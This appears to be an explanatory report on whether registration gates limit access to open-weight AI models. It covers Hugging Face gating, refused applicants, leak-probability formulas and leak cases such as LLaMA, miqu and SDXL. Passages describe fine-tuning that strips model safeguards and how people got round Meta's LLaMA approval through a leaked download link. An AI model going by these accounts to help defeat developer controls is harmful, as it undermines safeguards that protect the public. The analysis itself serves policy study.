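# Gated and ungated model downloads: do registration requirements limit who can obtain open weights?

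## What gated and ungated downloads are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download them immediately. Others first require a name and email address, acceptance of terms, a wait while they review an application, or payment. Any condition a person must meet before the download starts is a gate.

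Hugging Face is the main host, or site that stores and serves weights, for open-weight models. It carried about 1.9 million models when *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed its download records. People often call open-weight models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "open-weight" instead because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

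Whether a gate keeps weights from people who intend harm depends on what they could do with a copy and how else they could get one.

### What a download gives its holder

Some open-weight models can run on a single graphics card. One example is Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights that Meta published in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page offers a compressed version as a single 16.8-gigabyte file, which fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Meta measured an average loss of 1% across 15 benchmarks from the compression. Once downloaded, the model runs without a network connection. Altering it takes better hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a light form of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) needs one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and full fine-tuning needs eight of them.

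A developer cannot see what people do with a model after they download it. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells users of Llama, its older family of open-weight models, that it has no access to what they type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, and that they decide where it runs. Meta gives this as an answer about privacy, but it also means that Meta cannot notice misuse. A company that keeps a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, close accounts, and correct a flaw for every user at once.

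People who have a model's weights can also remove the safeguards its developer built in, so it matters who gets the weights. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites some experiments in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples was enough to do this. It also identifies modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

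Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall that copy. A host can delete the page, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people who have copies install a corrected version. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a developer may withdraw any user's access at any time. This closes the page to the user but does not delete a file the user has already downloaded.

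People can also get a gated model's weights without passing the gate. In a leak, a recipient passes the weights on, or someone takes them, against the developer's terms, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. A re-upload is a copy that someone other than the developer posts, with or without permission. For instance, Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* page offers the unmodified weights of a gated image model without the gate. A derivative is a version that somebody has compressed, converted to another file format, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Longpre and colleagues count a model as a derivative only if it inherits another model's weights, not if it borrows only the design or code. A re-upload or derivative of a gated model is an ungated copy if people can download it without passing the gate.

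### The range of release

Developers have several options between publishing a file for everyone and keeping it to themselves. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models with open weights, data and code. Gates do not figure in their scale. Llama 4, whose applicants Meta reviews, counts there simply as available for download. For the question of who obtains the weights, a different division is more useful:

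- With no gate, the download starts on request. Meta released Muse Glimmer this way, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and a user needs only a short command to fetch it. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* has the same licence and likewise no gate.
- With automatic approval, the gate opens as soon as the user submits the form. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives this as the default for any developer who switches a gate on. An example is the image model on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* page, where a user logs in, agrees to share contact information and accepts a non-commercial licence. Black Forest Labs mentions no further review there. The European Open Source AI Index also lists the model as gated in 2026.
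- With manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each applicant. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions for Llama, the company reviews what applicants have entered, which can take up to a few days, and then notifies successful ones by email.
- Under vetted access, the developer releases weights only to applicants whose identity, institution and purpose it has verified. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, comes closest among current models. On Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form the company limits the weights to non-commercial use, grants access at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two to three business days.
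- Under hosted access, people use the model on the developer's or a cloud company's machines and never receive the weights. Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 in this form too, on a public server that handles a narrower set of molecules than the downloadable version.

These categories are less distinct than a list suggests. Manual approval means that the developer can refuse a request, but not necessarily that anyone reads the form closely. Requests for AlphaFold 3's weights may not be fully vetted either. Boston University tells its researchers to enter the university's web address, state whether they will share the weights with colleagues, and expect a reply in a few hours to a few days. A reply within hours suggests a fairly light check, at least for applicants from a well-known university.

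A company may also gate some models and not others. Meta still gates Llama but offers the newer Muse Glimmer without a gate, so a gate on one model is weak evidence of how the developer releases its others.

### What a developer might want from a gate

There are four things a gate might do, and a gate that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

A developer who wants to deny some people the weights needs manual approval or vetting, because automatic approval gives the file to everyone who completes the form. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user named hallowheart wrote that Meta had turned down a request for SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The applicant gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and described the purpose as non-commercial research on robots. On Hugging Face, a user whom the developer rejects cannot ask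 again. One complaint is not enough to judge whether Meta refuses the people who would do harm.

A more modest aim is to delay access. A review might hold up each applicant for three days. A developer can also make the general public wait much longer while a small group tries the model. Hugging Face describes giving access to early research models before their wider release as a common use of gates. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same idea as staged release, in which a developer gives the model to progressively larger groups so that testers can find weaknesses before everyone has it. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. If a test during the early stage reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can still cancel the wider release, but a three-day wait for one applicant offers no such opportunity once other people have the weights.

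A gate might also deter misuse by people the developer approves. Someone who has given a real name and email address is no longer anonymous, and Hugging Face lets the developer download a report of the users with access. Knowing this, a person may hesitate to misuse the model, or may never apply. This works only on people who believe the record can be traced to them. It should do little to deter someone who signs up under a false name or gets an ungated copy without registering.

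The remaining purpose is to serve the developer's own interests. Making users accept a licence before the download gives the developer evidence that they agreed to its terms, which may help in a later dispute. The developer also learns who its users are. Meta tells people who request Llama 3.1 405B that it will collect, store, process and share the information they provide. Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences to firms that want to run its open weights themselves, so it has a business reason to show non-commercial terms to everyone who downloads FLUX.2 dev. A gate can serve these interests without stopping anyone who would misuse the model, so its presence is only weak evidence that the developer meant to limit who can obtain the weights, and even weaker evidence that it succeeded.

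### How common gates are

Gated models account for a small share of downloads. The best figures come from Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face and could use its internal records. They compiled the site's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. To keep automatic processes from inflating the totals, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site, and 97.6% of all downloads.

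The 851,000 models were too many to check for gates by hand, so the study sampled the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks. Because many models recurred from week to week, the sample contained 2,875 distinct models, which together made up 49.6% of downloads. Trained annotators recorded whether each one required users to accept terms or enter information before downloading it.

Gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions made up 2.4%, and models that also required them to share information made up 1.2%. Both shares were 0.0% through the end of 2022. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, which is true of the period as a whole, but the growth was not steady. The share for models that only required acceptance of conditions rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell in 2025. Nearly all of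 the overall increase in gating had happened by the end of 2024.

The true figure could be higher or lower than the measured one. The annotators examined only popular models, and gates may be more or less common among the hundreds of thousands of others. Each percentage is also a share of downloads, not models. If a gate discourages people, the gated model gets fewer downloads and the measured share shrinks, so a low figure could mean that few developers use gates or that gates discourage many people. The annotators also recorded only whether a model was gated when they looked, so a model whose gate had already been removed would presumably have been recorded as never having had one.

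Download counts are of limited use for studying misuse because they don't record who downloaded a model or why. They also don't establish that a person used the model. Longpre and colleagues found that one popular piece of software automatically downloads a small, old model whenever its developers test their code. One download may supply a thousand people if the recipient shares the file, and copies shared outside Hugging Face are not counted. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' weights accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and someone who downloads a compressed version of Llama from an ungated page has obtained a gated model through an ungated download. Most importantly, download counts leave out everyone who saw the form and gave up, everyone the developer refused, and whatever those people did next.

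### What would count as a gate working

The people a gate might stop differ greatly in how hard they will try to get a model. A casual misuser would misuse a model if it were easy to get but will put little effort into getting it. A determined misuser is a person, group or state willing to spend time or money, or to deceive, to get it. Someone who wants to make a fake nude picture of a classmate on a whim is probably casual, and a fraud ring that expects to earn money from a model is probably determined, though either type can commit the same act. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish the many users who will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards from the highly motivated malicious actors who are the concern. Measuring a gate's effect on all misusers together could therefore mislead, because the gate might turn away most of the casual ones and none of the people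 able to do the most damage.

Bengio and colleagues discuss judging an open release by its marginal risk, the amount by which it raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A gate can be judged the same way, by how much it lowers danger compared with publishing the same weights openly. That depends on how many would-be misusers the gate leaves without a usable model, and for how long. The number of applications a developer rejects is a poor guide to this, because an applicant whom Meta turns down may find an ungated copy the same afternoon or settle for a substitute, meaning another ungated model that serves the purpose about as well. The gate has then delayed that person by only a few hours. It has a larger effect on someone who gives up for good, or who gets a model only after the developer has found and fixed a problem.

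## What a registration gate checks and whom it turns away

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* page, anyone who wants a gated model must log in to a Hugging Face account, open the model's page in a web browser and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. Each person applies individually, so a university or company cannot get approval for all its staff at once.

The developer can add questions to the form. Hugging Face's sample form asks for the applicant's company, country and purpose, and has a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only.

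If the gate uses manual approval, the request then waits on a list until a person or a program accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face lets developers write such programs, and suggests this to those who screen applicants on their own website or charge for access. Meta, for example, took applications on its own site when it first released Llama 2.

To download the files, the user must show that the request comes from an approved account. A browser does this automatically while the user is logged in. Someone who downloads with a script has to supply an access token, a string of characters that identifies the account.

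The developer can download a report on everyone who has applied for access. It gives each applicant's username, Hugging Face profile name, email address, and request status, along with the times of the request and the decision. Hugging Face lists no field for whether an approved user downloaded the model.

### What the developer knows about an applicant

Hugging Face itself supplies only a few of these facts. The rest come from the applicant.

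| Information | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Username | The logged-in account | Which account made the request |
| Email address | The account | Where to write to the applicant |
| Location, if the developer uses it | The internet address of the connection | Where the connection appears to come from |
| Name, date of birth, country, employer, purpose | The applicant | What the applicant has declared |
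| Acceptance of terms | A click or a ticked box | That someone using the account agreed |

Location is the only fact about an applicant that the gate can check without relying on their word. Hugging Face lets developers block users whose internet address is in the European Union, for models whose licences exclude the region. Developers would have to confirm an applicant's employer or purpose outside Hugging Face's system.

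Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* form collects more than the minimum, asking for the applicant's name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. Meta asks for applicants' legal names and the organisation's full name "with all corporate identifiers", and warns that people who don't follow these instructions may not get any models. According to Meta's *Getting the models*, applicants then choose models and accept a licence, and Meta emails them a download link. Applicants therefore need a working email address, but Meta doesn't ask for documents to support the name, date of birth or employer.

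People can also apply for Llama through Hugging Face. A test page Meta keeps there shows how the company sets up such a form. Applicants enter their name, date of birth, country and affiliation, and the software adds a location based on their IP address. Meta could compare that location with the country the applicant entered. A similar test page, from an account named sselvan-dnu, adds a menu of job titles: student, research graduate, AI researcher, AI developer or engineer, reporter, and other.

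None of these forms has a field for what the applicant wants to do with the model. Unless Meta investigates applicants in some other way, it decides who may have Llama knowing only roughly who they claim to be. Meta does collect legal names, dates of birth and full company names, which a company would need to check applicants against a sanctions list. That may be the main use of the form, though Meta doesn't explain how it decides whom to approve.

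### Which gates remain in 2026

In August 2026, about three years after releasing Llama 2, Meta still gated the model and told visitors to the page with its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* to share their contact information. The company also gates its image model SAM 3.1.

Google has kept the registration gate on Gemma 3 but dropped it for the newer Gemma 4. In August 2026, users had to log in and accept Google's licence to download the compressed Gemma 3 model from Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf* page. Google told them that it processes requests immediately, which amounts to automatic approval. Google's *gemma-4-E4B* page, for one of the smaller Gemma 4 versions, offers the 16-gigabyte weights file without a form.

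Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) describes the new models as the company's most capable open ones and recommends their Apache 2.0 licence because developers already understand its terms. Google probably gated Gemma 3 because users had to accept the company's own licence, and dropped the gate for Gemma 4 when it switched to a standard one. If the gate had been meant to keep a dangerous model from the wrong people, Google would have had more reason to gate Gemma 4.

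Black Forest Labs still gated FLUX.2 dev in March 2026. It has since added FLUX 3 Image Klein and FLUX 3 Action to its open-weight models. It lists both as available on Hugging Face but doesn't state whether users must fill in a form first.

### Two kinds of mistake

A developer who reviews applications can mistakenly admit a misuser or refuse someone who has a legitimate use for the model. Automatic approval avoids refusing legitimate users but admits every misuser who applies. Manual approval is better at keeping out misusers only if the developer refuses a larger share of them than of other applicants.

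It is hard to separate misusers from legitimate users with a form that relies on applicants' own declarations. If misusers answer plausibly, so that their forms show the same mix of names, employers and job titles as those of students and engineers, any rule the developer applies to the answers will refuse about the same share of both groups. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 100,000 applicants are misusers and the developer refuses a tenth of all applications. It turns away about 10 misusers and 9,990 legitimate users, and the other 90 misusers get the model. A stricter rule would stop more misusers, but only by refusing more legitimate users in the same proportion.

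Even if the developer could tell the groups apart fairly well, most refusals would be mistakes, because misusers are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants were misusers, and the developer refused 90% of them and 5% of the legitimate users. It would turn away 90 misusers and 4,995 legitimate users, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. The other ten misusers would still get the weights, and any of them could pass the file on. A developer might reasonably accept this many mistaken refusals for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but they are much harder to justify for a small chatbot or a tool that outlines objects in photographs.

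Some misusers will fill in the form carelessly or give a name that the developer already has reason to distrust. The developer can refuse these people, but carelessness is a poor sign of bad intent. In *First Day Here*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone starting a business suspected that Meta had refused their request for Llama because they had typed "Independent" as their affiliation. Another applicant, in *Resubmit Model Card for LLaMA 3.1 / 3.2 on Hugging Face*, blamed two refusals on not having filled out the forms properly. Both were guessing, but Meta does warn that it may refuse people who ignore its instructions about names. A determined misuser has good reason to follow those instructions, whereas a student who wants to try a model for an afternoon may not bother. A rule against sloppy forms could therefore exclude a larger share of legitimate users than of determined misusers.

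Asking applicants about their purpose would be of limited help. Several people whom Meta refused SAM 3.1 later described their plans in public posts, and they made nearly the same promises. Three ruled out surveillance and military use in almost the same words. They may all have been sincere, but anyone can write that, and a person planning surveillance would have the most reason to.

### Who reports being refused

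Many applicants have complained that Meta refused them without giving a reason. They come from varied and mostly unremarkable backgrounds, by their own accounts. In *Access request rejected for meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, hugepofs describes themselves as a self-taught programmer in Arkansas who wanted to build personal tools and was trying AI for the first time. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a student in France says they needed Llama for online courses they had paid for, but Meta rejected their requests for every version of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The student reported a rejection in under 30 seconds and inferred from the speed that no human had reviewed the request. That is plausible, since developers can automate their decisions.

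People at universities have also reported refusals. In *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, a developer at a US university says they applied for Llama 3.3 on Meta's website and then on Hugging Face, and Meta refused both times. The rejection emails were about eligibility for Llama 2. A student at the University of Wisconsin-Madison reported a refusal in *Access Request*, a thread started by ddonetskov.

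Similar complaints followed the release of SAM 3.1 in 2026. Meta refused the following applicants, by their own account:

- hallowheart, the robotics researcher from Harbin mentioned earlier.
- Issea-Occupia, in *Request for Reconsideration / Reset of Rejected SAM 3.1 Access*, an undergraduate at Xidian University who wanted to compare methods for picking out objects in three-dimensional scenes.
- landrock0720, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, an independent researcher labelling images for the inspection of industrial materials.
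- liangzi001, in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an independent developer in China who makes three-dimensional characters and props.
- CUDDLIU, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, an engineer at a Shanghai robotics company working on how robots recognise stairs and obstacles.
- zrcml123, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, who was building a tool for labelling images and did not remember knowingly submitting a full application.

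Some of these refusals may have been justified. Nobody has verified what the applicants wrote about themselves, and someone planning misuse could post the same appeal to get a second chance. People who got access had no reason to complain, so the posts don't show how often Meta refuses applicants. Still, it is hard to believe that so many hobbyists, students and engineers were all planning harm, and Meta had little information to tell whether they were.

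Better evidence of mistakes comes from cases in which the same person got different decisions. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reported that Meta had refused them on Hugging Face after they had obtained the same model from Meta's own website. The applicant who blamed two refusals on poorly completed forms later got approval for Llama 3.3. Neither person had become more or less dangerous between applications. Different answers on the form might explain the different decisions, but then Meta was judging the form more than the person. The refusal on Hugging Face also didn't keep the model from the first user, who already had it from Meta's site.

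Some users lack access without having been refused. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao had approval from Meta for academic research but still could not open the files on Hugging Face. The person who replied believed approval from Meta and approval on Hugging Face were independent, in which case Shao only needed to apply again. In *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, chris16482, the co-founder of an Australian company, was still waiting for a decision.

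The length of the wait is also uncertain. osanseviero, in *[READ IF YOU DO NOT HAVE ACCESS] Getting access to the model*, a Hugging Face employee, told Llama 3 applicants in 2024 that Meta reviewed applications about once an hour. One user replied that they had been waiting more than a week. Meta estimates a wait of up to a few days.

Developers could make refusals less baffling with little effort. Hugging Face lets them attach a reason of up to 200 characters to a rejection. They can also reset a request so that the person can apply again, which several of the SAM 3.1 applicants were asking for. Giving reasons would also help misusers correct their answers, but a developer that relies on unverified answers already has little protection against people who choose them carefully.

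### Refusals by country

Many applicants suspect that Meta refuses people because of where they live. *Access request FAQ*, posted by samuelselvan for Meta's Llama organisation on Hugging Face, addresses why Meta rejected a request and why people could not get access from China or Russia. It gives the same answer to both questions: Llama 3 is available worldwide "except in comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions". The FAQ does not state whether Meta counts China or Russia among them.

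In the thread that ddonetskov started, one user reported a refusal from Kazakhstan and blamed racism. Another claimed that Meta does not distribute Llama 3.1 to citizens of China and Russia. Neither offered evidence of a rule. The Wisconsin student in the same thread was refused while in the United States, so location cannot explain every refusal.

The SAM 3.1 complaints are more suggestive. Of the six people Meta refused, four named a Chinese university or company or said they lived in China, and the other two mentioned no country. The one applicant who named another country, the Australian, had not received a refusal. Meta may have been refusing applicants in China, but the same pattern could appear if many people in China applied and a few of those Meta refused for other reasons complained. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many applicants in China Meta approved.

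Barring a whole country would be an imprecise way to stop misuse. Meta would refuse legitimate users there along with misusers, and would learn nothing about the intentions of applicants elsewhere.

Approval rates would show much about whom registration gates turn away, but neither Meta's FAQ nor Hugging Face's documentation gives any. Developers have the data to calculate them. Hugging Face shows developers separate lists of pending, accepted and rejected users, and Meta records each applicant's country. Meta could publish the number of approvals and refusals for each country without naming anyone. Those figures would show how often it refuses people and whether location matters, but not how many approved applicants misused the models.

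### Cutting off access and keeping records

A developer might defend its gate even if the gate cannot recognise misusers. Even when approval is automatic, the developer gets a list of the people who asked for the model, and can withdraw someone's access or refuse them the next model.

Withdrawing a user's access does not delete copies they have already downloaded. The Llama 2 licence requires users to delete the model if Meta ends their agreement, but Meta has to rely on them to do it. The developer also needs a way to find out about misuse. On its hosted service, Black Forest Labs can ban customers it catches breaking its rules. When people misuse its open weights elsewhere, it sends takedown requests to the websites and businesses involved.

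Refusing later access is more promising. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a feature that lets a developer put a whole family of models behind one form. One approval or rejection then applies to every model in the group, including any the developer adds later. A user whom the developer cuts off would lose access to corrected versions and more capable successors. The threat is effective only if the successors are gated too. Google could bar someone from Gemma 3 today, but that person could still download the more capable Gemma 4, which has no gate. Meta has weakened its position in the same way by releasing Muse Glimmer without a gate.

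A developer that discovers a serious flaw can use the list of applicants to write to people who have the model. Black Forest Labs also reserves the right to contact known deployers of FLUX.2 dev at random and check that they use the filters or manual review its licence requires. This is an advantage over allowing anonymous downloads, though the companies most likely to cooperate are those that gave their real names. Black Forest Labs may also know of many deployers from their public websites, without the gate's records.

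The list is less useful for finding out who misused a model, because it contains whatever identity each applicant supplied and omits anyone who got the weights from someone else. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, kno10 told a developer who had gated a permissively licensed model that anyone could legally post an ungated copy, which would make the developer's download statistics wrong. The list of who has the model would be incomplete for the same reason.

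A leak is also harder to trace when more people have registered. If a model leaks from a group of 20 testers whom the developer knows, the developer can question all 20. FLUX.2 dev had 223,253 downloads in a single month in early 2026. Many were probably repeat downloads, but even a tenth as many names would be too many to investigate one by one.

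## How approved recipients leak weights

The more people a developer approves, the more likely a leak becomes and the harder it is to trace. Every approved recipient gets a complete working file that is easy to copy. If even one recipient posts it publicly, anyone can get it, including people the developer refused and people who would never have given their names.

A leak is also hard to reverse. Several of the leaks described below spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which each downloader also sends pieces of the file to others, so there is no central copy for the developer to get deleted.

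### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose a developer approves N people, and each has the same probability p of ever leaking the weights, whatever the others do. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. All N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The probability that any one recipient will leak the weights is unknown. If it were 0.1% and recipients acted independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients, 50% with 693, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.9% with 10,000.

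Better screening lowers p, but p has to be very small to offset a large N. A developer with 10,000 recipients would need a p of about 1 in 95,000 to keep the chance of a leak to 10%. A form that relies on applicants' own declarations seems unlikely to achieve that.

A similar calculation gives the time to the first leak. Let r be the chance that a given recipient leaks on a given day. For small r, N recipients together leak at a rate of Nr per day. The chance that none has leaked after t days is then e^(−Nrt), and the average wait for the first leak is 1/(Nr) days. If r is 1 in 100,000, or about 0.4% a year, the average wait is 1,000 days with 100 recipients, 100 days with 1,000 and 10 days with 10,000.

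At the same rate, a developer who gave the weights to 20 testers for 30 days would face a 0.6% chance of a leak, which is fairly encouraging for small trials. The rate is discouraging for any gate meant to admit thousands of people and prevent leaks for years.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The least realistic assumption is that recipients act independently. They read the same forums and hear the same complaints about the developer, so they may all become more willing to leak at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody would leak and a 50% chance that everyone has a p of 0.2%. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 43%. Among 10,000, it falls from near certainty to about 50%. For a given average p, shared influences make at least one leak less likely than the formula implies.

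Differences between recipients, by contrast, make a leak more likely for the same average risk. If 999 out of 1,000 recipients would never leak and the last one certainly would, the average risk is again 0.1%, but a leak is certain. A developer therefore gains more from finding the few risky applicants than from making the average applicant slightly more careful.

More people may be able to leak the weights than the developer thinks. When a university or company gets approval, its students, staff and system administrators may all be able to copy them. Thieves who break into a recipient's computers can also leak the weights.

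Developers also tend to approve people gradually. If a developer approved 100 people a day and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking the weights on any given day, the average wait for the first leak would be about 40 days, by which time the developer would have approved about 4,000 people. The leak rate probably also changes over time, because a new model that many people want is more tempting to leak than one that newer models have surpassed.

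Finally, p depends on the gate. If anyone can get the weights by filling in a form, leaking them helps other people only a little. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the week after the model's release. If Meta had approved them all, a p of 0.1% would imply 150 leakers. But 0.1% might be far too high for a model that so many people could get by asking. The formula is most useful for gates that keep out many people who badly want the model, such as the one Meta put on the first LLaMA.

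### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was using a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It said it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories.

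On 3 March, seven days later, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that the machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and confirmed that they matched. The link "quickly proliferated across the internet", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

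After LLaMA leaked, one user submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) to add the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the request as mocking the application process. Some people already resented that process, and 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reports that Meta had refused applicants without giving a reason. Such refusals increase the number of people who would welcome a leak, and perhaps the number who would help with one.

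The best account of how the weights spread comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posted the transcript of an interview with The Verge as shawwn (2023). Presser began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently left it in by accident. Presser used the link to download the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, had the model running within about half an hour, and told everyone about the link.

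Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that does not charge for downloads. Presser then changed a download script to fetch the weights from the new copy, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

Meta responded quickly but gained very little. The gate was also flawed, because Meta checked who was applying but then sent out a link that worked for anyone who had it.

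Presser thought the leaker was more likely to be someone whose application Meta had approved than a Meta employee. If Meta gave each recipient a different download link, as Presser supposed, it could have identified the leaker from the link in the torrent. Presser's inference is plausible, but Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the leak.

#### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Meta also said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

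At the same time, Meta tried to get copies taken down. On Hugging Face, osanseviero told users in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested the removal of a page for unauthorised distribution. The site's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. Later in March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download script. By then people had been sharing the torrent for more than two weeks, and removing the script did not affect the copies they already had.

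#### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, the leaders of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg criticising how Meta had restricted access to LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and argued that Meta should have known people would spread the model widely given the "seemingly minimal protections" around its release. They also said Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk.

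In their letter to Meta, the senators asked how many researchers it had approved, what criteria it had used, what safeguards it had against public distribution, and whether it had considered giving researchers hosted access instead. Without the number of approvals, N in the formula, outsiders cannot tell whether LLaMA leaked because Meta approved a great many people or because it was unlucky with a few. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

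Part of the senators' complaint would have applied even without the leak. They pointed out that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note in which the user pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. An approved recipient's copy would do the same, but the leak increased the number of people who could generate such notes.

#### What people did with the leaked model

At the time, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers quoted by The Verge, responded to such warnings by noting that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models.

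The early examples after the leak are surprisingly mild, and not all of them depended on it:

- People used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators cited a Vice article about this whose headline refers to the leaked model.
- Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it down shortly after release. The senators mentioned its incorrect and troubling answers, but this was a university project and not an attempt to do harm.
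- Somebody made a chatbot that produced hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, its maker claimed to have downloaded the model legitimately.

If the maker of the hate-speech chatbot was telling the truth, the gate failed because the wrong person got approval, and the leak was irrelevant. The shortage of worse examples is only mildly reassuring, because a fraudster has no reason to disclose which model wrote an email and the recipient usually cannot tell.

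Stella Biderman, director of the research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies and the academics they share research with, and make it harder for people to release things. Meta, at least, went on to release its next model more openly. After receiving more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, it released Llama 2 in July 2023 free of charge and allowed commercial use. It kept a registration form but stopped trying to limit the model to researchers.

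### Four other leaks

#### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion, an image model, leaked about six months before LLaMA. Its developers first offered the weights only to researchers. Stability AI told researchers in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August 2022 that Hugging Face would host the weights "once you get access". The company was already planning a public release.

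The model reportedly leaked on 4chan before its public release, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to 17 August, a week after the announcement and five days before the release. Its entry relies on a single news report and does not identify the leaker. Mind Matters (2022) reports that Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" and stressed the company's work on safety, including a filter for offensive images, though users could switch the filter off.

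This is the clearest case of harmful use soon after a leak, but anyone who missed the leak could download the same model five days later.

#### SDXL 0.9, July 2023

Stability AI used a research stage again for SDXL 0.9, an image model it announced in late June 2023. Applicants had to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and could use the model only for research while Stability AI collected feedback. The company planned to release the finished version, SDXL 1.0, in mid-July.

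According to Civitai, a site where people share image models, a number of testers and community creators had early access along with researchers. The weights reached torrent sites before the planned release date of 18 July, so the gate restricted access for less than four weeks. Civitai does not identify who leaked them. Even a perfectly enforced academic email requirement could not have ruled out a leak, because people other than researchers also had copies.

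Civitai uploaded the model but kept it closed until Stability AI authorised access. Civitai did not mention misuse of the leaked model, but warned about malicious files that other people were passing off as SDXL. A gate can contribute to this problem because people who cannot get a file from its developer may take one from a stranger, and files in some older model formats can run code when opened. Stability AI later made SDXL 0.9 available to everyone, though Civitai noticed no announcement.

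#### miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unknown language model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model did very well on some tests and used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately for publicity.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, attributed the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the customers had the weights for at most about four months before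 the leak.

This case fits badly with a p of 0.1%, because ten recipients with that probability would have only a 1% chance of a leak. Mistral may have been unlucky, but it makes more sense to count the employees with access to the file than the customers, since a contract with a company does little to restrain an employee who finds the model exciting and expects not to get caught.

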